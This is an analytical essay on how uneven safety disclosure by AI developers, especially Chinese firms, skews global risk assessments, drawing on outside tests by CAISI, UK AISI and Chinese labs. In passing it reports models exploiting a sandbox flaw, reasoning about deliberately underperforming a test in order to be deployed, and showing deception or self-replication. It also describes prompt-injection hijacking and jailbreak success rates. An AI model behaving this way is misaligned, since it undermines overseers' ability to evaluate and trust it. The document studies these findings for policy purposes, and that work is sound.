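But size explains less than one might expect. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Meta can all afford to hire biologists for dangerous-capability tests. Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller and came second and third in the Transparency Index, and Zhipu is a start-up. Cost plausibly explains why dangerous-capability tests are missing at small companies, but it does little to explain why a large company doesn't disclose its training data or energy use, since it must already have that information.

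At the large companies, priorities seem to affect disclosure more than money does. Concordia AI mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, years after the company could first afford one. If the department starts to run evaluations, ByteDance will have results it could disclose.

Competition adds to the pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. Liu expects AI to do this work as well as Liu does within a year but continues anyway, reasoning that other companies would build the same systems even if DeepSeek held back. Liu's argument is about whether to take part in the race, but people who think this way also have little reason to delay a launch for an evaluation that their rivals might skip.

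### The reward for publishing

The clearest report of an unpublished test concerns DeepSeek. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks, meaning severe risks to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek did not publish the results. Chang and Hsiao, who summarise the story, add that attempts to get DeepSeek's comment failed and that the timing and scope of the evaluation are unknown. It may therefore have been as thorough as one of Anthropic's evaluations, or cursory.

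In the same article, Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, offers a plausible explanation for the silence. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money. In China, a company that describes its model as risky may have trouble with regulators and investors.

Lee similarly argues that Chinese developers worry most about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, because violations can jeopardise future business. Such a company has good reason not to volunteer examples of its model misbehaving. This seems the best explanation for cases where a company has run a test but not published the results, but the evidence is an anonymous report and the judgement of a few observers. Fear of the results could also stop a company from testing at all, since it would then have no results that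 could leak.

DeepSeek has since published unflattering results. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, it described how users could get around its models' safeguards and found R1 "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls, tech360.tv reported. People in China celebrated the paper, and it trended on social media. Fang Liang, cited by the site, thinks peer review could encourage other Chinese companies to disclose more if they want to appear in leading journals.

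The *Nature* paper weakens the idea that publishing bad news is too risky for Chinese companies. Publication in a famous journal brought DeepSeek prestige, which an ordinary system card might not. The paper also came out about eight months after R1, when anyone who wanted the model had already had time to download it. Companies may need something in return for disclosure, and a journal can offer that without a change in the law. The state institute CAICT offered another incentive in 2026. It invited companies to register for safety tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow, according to ChinAI.

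### Different ideas of what is dangerous

In February 2026, industry insiders responded to criticism of Chinese AI companies by telling the *South China Morning Post* that they manage AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them through a Western lens. The Star's reprint of the article, *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, also reports that developers stress the cultural context of safety.

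The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Lee argues that this blurs the boundaries between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. He describes the American debate as one between safety and speed and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. When Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk in September 2026, political security came first. Chen warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. By this standard, a company that has spent months making sure its model will not produce such material has done a lot of safety work, but a search for bioweapons tests would not find any of it.

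The defence works for harmful speech, on which countries disagree. It is much weaker for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A pathogen is equally dangerous in Shanghai and Chicago, and people all over the world download Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders also cannot check whether a company manages risk well in its own way unless it publishes its methods.

Opinion within China varies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges in a report that people could lose control of advanced AI, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. A developer that shares this view would probably not pay for tests of deception or self-copying. If it published nothing about loss of control, the most likely reason would be that it had no results.

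Other Chinese experts take the danger much more seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. One expert says that AI could in the long run replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI is an American research institute that has long warned about human extinction from AI, and it has an interest in finding allies, so the collection is better evidence that some Chinese experts hold this view than that the view is common.

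In July 2025, scientists from China and the West, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, signed a statement in Shanghai calling on governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers before deployment, including internal tests and third-party evaluations. Chinese legal experts have also drafted AI laws, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026. The drafts have no legal force, but they show that people in China, as well as foreign critics, want stricter rules.

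Some Chinese institutions have also taken up these concerns. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier risks. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AI Frontiers asks whether the association is a serious commitment or mostly talk. Lee thinks the people focused on frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, which seems right given that no rule yet requires the tests they want. Still, the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

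Distrust of American companies may make some Chinese developers reluctant to publish long documents about catastrophic risk, a format closely associated with Anthropic and OpenAI. They may see such documents as part of a rival's campaign, although no one has shown that this affects what they publish. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, wrote that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

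These explanations fit American and European companies less well. Meta and Mistral do not answer to the CAC, and both signed the Seoul commitments. They can also raise money from investors who are used to reading about AI risk. The remaining possible explanations are cost, competition and a belief that the severe risks are exaggerated, and outsiders can seldom tell which of these led to a company's decision.

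### The US-China dialogue

Governments could in principle exchange information that companies will not publish. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match closely, and neither mentions publishing information about individual models.

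Little more was public by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which would be directly relevant to dangerous-capability testing, but China's public summary did not list that topic. Neither side appears to have published an account of a November meeting since then.

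Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Even a successful channel between Beijing and Washington might add nothing to a global assessment, because the *International AI Safety Report* could include a Chinese alert about a Chinese model only if one of the two governments shared it.

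## How missing developers distort a global assessment

An assessment based on published safety results describes only the developers that publish them. These developers probably differ from the rest, because companies' reasons for staying silent range from fear of bad publicity to doubt that a risk is real. The unpublished results are therefore missing not at random: whether a result becomes public depends on the result itself or on the kind of firm that holds it. If publication were a matter of chance, the gaps would do little harm, because the developers that disclose would resemble the others apart from some noise.

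If a developer's decision to publish safety results depended only on something outsiders can see, such as its size, statisticians could correct for the missing results by letting the small companies that publish stand in for the small ones that don't. This is hard for Chinese developers. Only three of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis examined came with tests of cyber or biological capabilities, so an assessor would have to let one or two unusual companies represent all the rest.

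### The size of the error

How far an assessment goes wrong depends on how many developers are missing and how much they differ from the others. Let *p* be the share of developers that disclose, *D* the average result among them and *N* the average among those that do not. If every developer counts equally, the true average is

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

An assessment that uses only the disclosers reports *D*. Subtracting the true average from *D* gives the error:

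*D* − *p* × *D* − (1 − *p*) × *N* = (1 − *p*) × (*D* − *N*)

An assessment that covers only developers that disclose is accurate if every developer discloses or if those that don't disclose do equally well. Suppose 4 of 10 developers disclose, and all 10 have the same number of models. If 90% of the disclosing developers' models pass a safeguards test and 70% of the others' would, the true pass rate is 78%. The assessment's figure of 90% is 12 points too high. That error is the 20-point difference between the groups multiplied by the 60% of developers that don't disclose.

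More detail from the same companies would help assessors know *D* more precisely, but they would still know nothing about *N*, even if Anthropic doubled the length of its 200-page system card.

The error can also go the other way. When tested, Chinese models would probably refuse politically sensitive questions more often than American models, because China's regulator requires them to refuse. An assessment based on American documents would understate how often models refuse such questions.

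The two groups can differ a lot even when nobody is hiding anything. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has an example from the labour market. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Anyone with only the American figures who assumed they held everywhere would have been badly wrong about Denmark.

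### What four developers out of ten can show

In practice nobody knows *N*, so an assessor cannot calculate the error, but can calculate the range of true averages that fits the published data. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed it. His book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) covers missing outcomes first and starts from the premise that every inference requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process as well as data.

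The simplest version makes almost no assumptions. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, traces it to Manski's 1990 work on treatment effects. Researchers can see how treated people fared, but not how untreated people would have fared with the treatment. Manski replaced the missing average with its lowest possible value, then its highest, and reported the range between the two results.

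Four of the ten developers disclose results, and 90% of their models pass, so they contribute 0.4 × 90%, or 36 points, to the true pass rate for all ten. The other six could add anywhere from 0 points, if all their models fail, to 60 points, if all pass. The published results are therefore consistent with any true pass rate from 36% to 96%.

The range is 60 points wide because six of the ten developers are missing. In general, its width is 1 − *p*, however many models the disclosers test and however well those models do. The published figure of 90% is near the top of the range, so it could be too low by at most 6 points but too high by as much as 54. A very high published pass rate can overstate the true rate by much more than it can understate it, but this does not show that the 90% figure is too high.

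A range this wide is not much use to a ministry, so an assessor will want to narrow it. Assuming that the silent developers do no better than the others lowers the top of the range to 90%. Assuming also that at least half of their models would pass raises the bottom to 66%. A Chinese developer could fairly object to either assumption, though both sound reasonable. Stronger assumptions give more powerful but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*.

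Better data can ease the dilemma, because the missing developers' pass rates are unpublished but can be measured. The average that Manski could not observe in 1990 was unobservable even in principle. If someone tested three of the six missing developers and found that 60% of their models passed, the range would shrink to between 54% and 84% without any assumption about why the companies had not published their results.

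The United Nations panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. If every American institution published everything and nobody else published anything, an assessment would cover 55% of those models, and the range of possible values for any pass rate would be 45 percentage points wide. Actual coverage is certainly lower, since many American developers publish little.

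### Why the most open companies can look the most dangerous

Missing results can make safeguards look better than they are. Uneven disclosure can also make companies that report misbehaviour look worse than those that don't, for example when a company reports that its model deceived users or broke out of a test environment.

Suppose two developers' models each misbehave 100 times a year. The open developer monitors its models closely, detects 80% of incidents and publishes 90% of those. The closed developer detects 20% and publishes 10% of those. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

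| | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents the developer detects | 80 | 20 |
| Incidents it publishes | 72 | 2 |

The open developer looks 36 times worse than the other in the public record, although the two are equally bad. It detects four times as many of its problems and publishes nine times as large a share of those it finds. A law that made both companies publish 90% of what they found would remove only the difference in publication, so the open developer would still look four times worse. Similarly, hospitals that look harder for errors record more of them.

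The closed company could also be far more dangerous without the record showing it. If its models misbehaved ten times as often, it would publish 20 incidents, fewer than a third of the open developer's 72. The two counts would match only if its models misbehaved 36 times as often.

The public record on real companies partly reflects which of them test for problems and publish the results. People know that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and became less honest under pressure because Anthropic looked for such behaviour and published what it found. A company that never ran those tests has no such findings on its record, even if its models behave the same way.

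When some developers don't disclose safety information, a global assessment can give the misleading impressions that safeguards are good across the industry and that misbehaviour is concentrated in the few companies that report it. A government that believed both would worry about the companies that report problems rather than the ones that don't.

### Whose documents the International AI Safety Report uses

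The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows a rough test of whether this happens in practice. Its chapter on what AI can do lists twelve language models among its examples and cites a document for each. Most of those documents come from the models' developers, which are spread over several countries. The sections on misuse, loss of control and risk management draw on a much narrower group of developers.

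| Part of the Safety Report | American | Chinese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models listed as examples | 3 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | 5 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu) | 4 (Cohere, LG, Mistral, the Swiss model Apertus) |
| Documents for those models that the three risk sections cite | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose biological and chemical risk assessments it summarises | 3 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
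| Safety frameworks it compares | 9 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI) | 0 | 3 (Cohere, G42, Naver) |

Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese models' technical documents elsewhere but not in the risk sections, presumably because those documents contain little about risk. The chapter on open-weight models mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba, but for how well their models perform. The chapter on risk management represents China with the industry pledge and the government's governance framework, which set out what companies should do. Each American company, by contrast, has its own entry describing which risks it covers and what it will do at each threshold.

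The comparison of frameworks covers companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but it leaves out Zhipu and Mistral, which also signed. The three companies from outside the United States are Canadian, South Korean and Emirati, so it has no framework from China or the European Union.

The section on biological and chemical weapons depends most heavily on a few companies. For the extra safeguards that developers added in 2025, Bengio and colleagues cite two documents from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Their chart comparing AI systems with human experts on tasks relevant to such weapons also uses figures from only these three companies.

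The Safety Report's strongest evidence that AI gives novices real help towards a biological weapon comes from an uplift study in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. In this one, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a weapon, compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect. The report's sections on misuse, loss of control and risk management cite the system card about a dozen times in total. Had Anthropic kept the uplift result private, the report's account of one of the gravest risks it covers would have been quite different.

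Evidence on cyberattacks is similarly concentrated. The Safety Report marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if most of its authors are affiliated with one. It finds that developers increasingly report attackers using their models, and all five references for that finding have the asterisk. In one reported case, AI did 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. The Safety Report credits this account to "one AI developer", which was Anthropic. The case shows that Anthropic was watching its users closely enough to notice, but it isn't evidence that attackers prefer Claude.

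The section on loss of control has two charts or illustrations of what models do, and both use only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One quotes written reasoning from OpenAI's o3 about possibly doing badly on a test on purpose in order to be deployed. The other, from the UK AI Security Institute, rates Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on steps a model would need to take to copy itself to new hardware. Company disclosure only partly explains this selection, because outside researchers also choose to study the best-known models. Whatever the cause, a reader who remembers which companies were named alongside the alarming quotations could conclude that their models are the ones that scheme, though the section has no matching results for Qwen or Grok.

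The Safety Report's evidence on safeguards includes a chart of success rates for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the model. The rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. Developers reported these rates, and Bengio and colleagues took them from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement may well be general, but the chart would look encouraging even if the developers missing from it had made no progress.

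### From a few companies to the industry

For the most part, Bengio and colleagues choose their words carefully. They write "multiple" or "several" developers where they have three, and they describe the companies in their comparison of frameworks as a subset of those that signed at Seoul. Some sentences are broader than the evidence, however:

- The chapter on risk management opens by stating that AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them. Many companies do not appear to do all of this, and no company can monitor a model that people run on their own computers.
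- A summary of developers' risk assessments begins with what "major AI developers" do before a release, then gives three examples. Alibaba and ByteDance are major developers by any ordinary standard.
- Publishing the results of tests before release in a model card or system card "has become common practice", according to the chapter on risk management. Among the large Chinese developers it is still rare.

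The claim about common practice matters most because it concerns disclosure itself, but it describes only the companies whose cards the writers read. A government official who accepted it would have no reason to ask which developers publish nothing.

The Safety Report acknowledges many other limits to its evidence. It says that developers keep much of what they know private, often for commercial reasons, and that they vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring. Some results on biological and chemical risk are too sensitive to publish, and the report says it is unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the danger. It also notes that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their own frameworks, and it calls for more research on how risks differ between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

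They do not work out which way the missing information pushes their findings. The chapter on risk management treats the problem mainly as a gap between developers, who know a lot, and everyone else. The gap between one developer and another, which determines *D* − *N*, gets much less attention. A sentence beside each major finding, giving the number of companies behind it and their countries, would let readers judge the direction for themselves. The writers already had the information to do this.

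### The UN panel's version of the problem

The United Nations panel's preliminary report names no model developers in its section on measuring AI, so a count by company is less informative here. The panel writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, apart from some disclosures required by law. It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and contrasts this with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

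This nearly describes data missing not at random, but the panel applies it to companies as a group. Like the Safety Report, the panel then makes some broad statements. For example, it reports that leading frontier developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, but warns that no outsider has verified those thresholds. The statement leaves out developers that have no thresholds, because their models have none to exceed.

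The panel recognises uneven coverage in research on AI's effects. It finds that the evidence comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. The panel's first comprehensive report could usefully extend this reasoning to uneven coverage of developers.

### Whether the companies that publish are the ones that matter

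The best defence of these assessments is that the companies that publish also build the most capable models, where the severe risks covered by the Safety Report should appear first. Because the best Chinese models are only months behind, a system card from Anthropic or OpenAI also gives a fair idea of what other companies' models will soon be able to do. On this view, evidence from three companies can be enough if their models are the most capable.

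The formula can account for this if an assessor weights each developer by how much of the risk its models carry, instead of counting every developer equally. If the disclosers carry 90% of the risk, then *p* is 0.9, and a 90% pass rate among them means that the weighted rate for all developers is between 81% and 91%. That would be precise enough for most purposes. Whether the defence works therefore depends on the disclosers' share of the particular risk being assessed, which varies a great deal.

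For questions about the limits of what AI can do, the share is high and the defence is strong. If Anthropic's best model cannot replace a world-leading specialist in weapons development, a weaker model probably can't either. But Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so the most capable models may not have system cards yet, even at companies that publish a great deal.

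Developers of widely downloaded models cannot see what people do with them and cannot make users install a fix. People who want to misuse a model can remove its safeguards by training it further, then run it offline where nobody is watching. Developers detect almost none of this misuse, even if they would gladly publish what they found. Reports of misuse will therefore come overwhelmingly from companies that run their models on their own servers, even if most misuse involves downloaded models.

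An average is also a poor measure of misuse risk, because attackers look for a model that will help them. The weakest safeguards on a sufficiently capable model therefore matter more than typical ones. Adding the missing developers to an assessment can reveal weaker safeguards than those already disclosed, or leave the weakest unchanged. On this measure, any error from leaving those developers out makes the world look safer than it is.

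Specialised biology models, which are trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins, are a real example. A wide range of research groups release them. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. The three large companies they discuss in the same section all added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, so an assessment based on them alone would suggest that protection is spreading. A separate study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Many of these tools are hard to use without training, but developers are adding chat interfaces that make them easier to operate.

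Developers can publish useful evidence about a downloadable model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. These results do not apply to the next Qwen or DeepSeek model, because they depend on what a model learned in training and how capable it is. A lag of some months in capability also gives little comfort, because once a downloadable model reaches the level at which Anthropic began to screen conversations, people will be able to run it without any screening.

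Many everyday harms, such as fake intimate images and convincing scam messages, do not require a frontier model, and people whom one system refuses can sometimes find another that has no safeguards. The United Nations panel adds that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, such as mobile-payment scams in East Africa. For these harms, the relevant developers are the ones whose products people in a given country use.

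Loss of control falls somewhere in between. The abilities it would require, such as long-term planning and evading oversight, should appear first in the most capable models, so results from the companies that disclose them are a good early warning. But whether a model is inclined to use those abilities against its operators depends on how its company trained it. If Claude rarely deceives its users, an assessor can infer little from that about a model whose developer never tested for deception. Some evidence suggests that separately developed models process information in similar ways, so they may share some weaknesses. But the danger also depends on what people allow a model to do. A government that connects a cheap, undocumented model to its power grid needs to know about that model, even if a better-documented one is more capable.

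## What outside testing shows about developers that publish little

Many developers that publish no safety results still let anyone download their models, so outsiders can run the missing tests. American, British and Chinese testers have examined models from most of the large Chinese developers since 2025. Their work has supplied many of the missing results on cyberattacks but far fewer on biological weapons. The Chinese models mostly had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the difference varies a lot by company and type of test.

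### Testing a model without its developer

Outside testers can download an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face, run it on their own servers and give it any task they like. The developer cannot refuse, limit the number of questions or watch what they ask. Another laboratory can later repeat the test on an identical copy. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, and the developer can change it from one week to the next. To test what a closed model can do with its filters off, outsiders need the developer's help, which SecureBio got from OpenAI.

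The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested GLM-5.2, a model that Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre ran the compressed version that Zhipu seems to serve to users, and first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to rule out errors in its own setup. Such checks matter because a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends.

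Downloaded weights come without any filters the developer has added to its own service. CAISI warns that tests of Zhipu's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI's findings therefore describe the model people get when they run their own copy. Those people can also train the model to stop refusing requests, but CAISI left the refusals in place, so it measured only how easily someone can misuse the model by asking.

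### CAISI's five assessments

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Department of Commerce. It has published five assessments of Chinese models, the latest jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Model | Developer | What the published findings cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | Capabilities, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, adoption |
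| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capabilities, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Capabilities, hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals on cyberattacks and biology |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Cyber capabilities, with a brief finding on safeguards |

The five reports cover only three of the nine Chinese developers in the SemiAnalysis count, and two of the reports contain no information on whether the model resists misuse.

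#### DeepSeek and the "12 times" figure

For the first assessment, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some tests measured how well agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as email, resist hijacking by prompt injection. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models tested to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

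This figure is easy to misread when shortened. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. In CAISI's test, a third party planted the instructions and the user was innocent, so the figure does not mean that DeepSeek's models are 12 times more willing to help criminals. It is also a ratio, which would be the same whether the rates were 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%.

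CAISI separately tested whether models would help criminals, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American reference models answered 8%. This result is more useful for assessing misuse because it includes both rates and concerns people who want to do harm.

#### GLM-5.2

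Zhipu published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI supplied results for all three. In cyberattacks, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's more restricted Mythos Preview.

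GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking surprisingly well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and hid it in emails, calendar events or documents. None hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered one malicious task and one delivery method, which may be why CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

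GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks fairly well. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose, it never refused. An attacker who asks for an exploit without saying what it is for may therefore get help.

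GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but far more than the American ones. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. A wrong answer about a pathogen would therefore count as a safeguard failure even if it would not help anyone build a weapon. The test shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than the American models to discuss dangerous biology, but not whether its answers would be much help.

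The American models also had an advantage in these safeguard tests. CAISI tested them with their developers' filters switched on, as ordinary customers use them, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters, as people who download them would use them. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between the two, but it is weak evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

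#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out quickly, on 23 July, but the testing was limited. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone.

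Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

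Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which averaged 76.2%, were unnamed. Readers can therefore see how far Kimi K3 is behind without knowing which companies' models are ahead.

#### What developers leave out of their own results

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro has no safeguard tests, but it shows unusually directly how developers select what they publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with American models released two months before it. CAISI ran its own set of tests, some of them not public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was released eight months before it. CAISI had committed to this set in advance, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

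DeepSeek's own results make its model look about six months more advanced than outside testing does. DeepSeek may have just reported the benchmarks that everyone in the industry uses, and a model can do better on public tests because it has seen similar questions in training. But if a developer's published capability scores can overstate a model's abilities that much, an assessor should also be wary of relying on the few safety results it publishes.

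### CAICT's unnamed models

China's most regular safety tests come from CAICT, the research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In 2025, Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, looked at three Chinese safety benchmarks started in 2023 and 2024. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that two had gone well over a year without an update, while CAICT was publishing new results every quarter. Ding also thought that CAICT's tests were narrowing to factual errors, but he withdrew that criticism after finding that he had missed its detailed tests of coding models.

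Those tests produced the July 2025 ratings of 15 models, two of which CAICT considered high risk. If those two are among the models CAICT doesn't name, they could be both of DeepSeek's models, two of Zhipu's four or two of Alibaba's nine. The share of DeepSeek's tested models rated high risk could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

Test results that do not name the model are nearly useless for comparing developers. CAICT reports that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it. No starting rate is given, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Without the model's name, other laboratories cannot repeat the test, users cannot avoid the model, and nobody can tell whether the next version fixed the problem. A global assessment could cite the finding as evidence that some Chinese models have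 weak safeguards, but could not count it towards coverage of any particular developer.

CAICT's results are much more useful when it names the model. In a joint test with the Chinese technology company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering. ChinAI also reports this finding, and anyone with a copy of R1 can check it.

CAICT probably has to promise some discretion to get companies to take part. It runs the benchmark with the same industry alliance that organised the Chinese safety pledge. Unnamed results can still show how common a problem is. For example, CAICT found that all 15 models in a test of factual accuracy made things up more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

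#### The 2026 rounds and the ministry's benchmark

CAICT's 2026 programme covers new kinds of product, including AI agents and smartphones. Companies register voluntarily, so one that expects to do badly can stay out, and the models CAICT certifies may look better than Chinese models in general. Even so, the second-quarter results for agents were mixed. The agents' content was mostly under control, but ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* reports high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas.

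In July 2026 another institute under the same ministry began work on a separate benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the assessment standard that Chinese chatbots already have to meet, so it may largely be a better way of testing for the same things. None of the six dimensions is about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the benchmark could improve a great deal in China without giving global assessors much information about severe risks.

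### Chinese tests of severe risks

Two Chinese organisations outside the ministries do test for severe risks, and both include Western models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western. The researchers tested for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow means that a model needs stronger safeguards, and red means that the developer should stop development or deployment.

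No model reached the red zone in any area, and none reached yellow for cyberattacks. Most were yellow for persuasion. On biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most of the models, and said it would need more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion. Some reasoning models reached yellow for deception or self-replication. The zones therefore show no simple divide between Chinese and Western models. However, all eight Chinese models came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and several were small. One had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's R1.

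The next major version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested a better selection of models. Eight of the 13 came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Two of those eight, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.8, are closed, so outsiders can test at least some Chinese models without the weights. But the update dropped biological and chemical risks from its new tests, so for most of these companies the laboratory has results on cyberattacks and deception but none on weapons.

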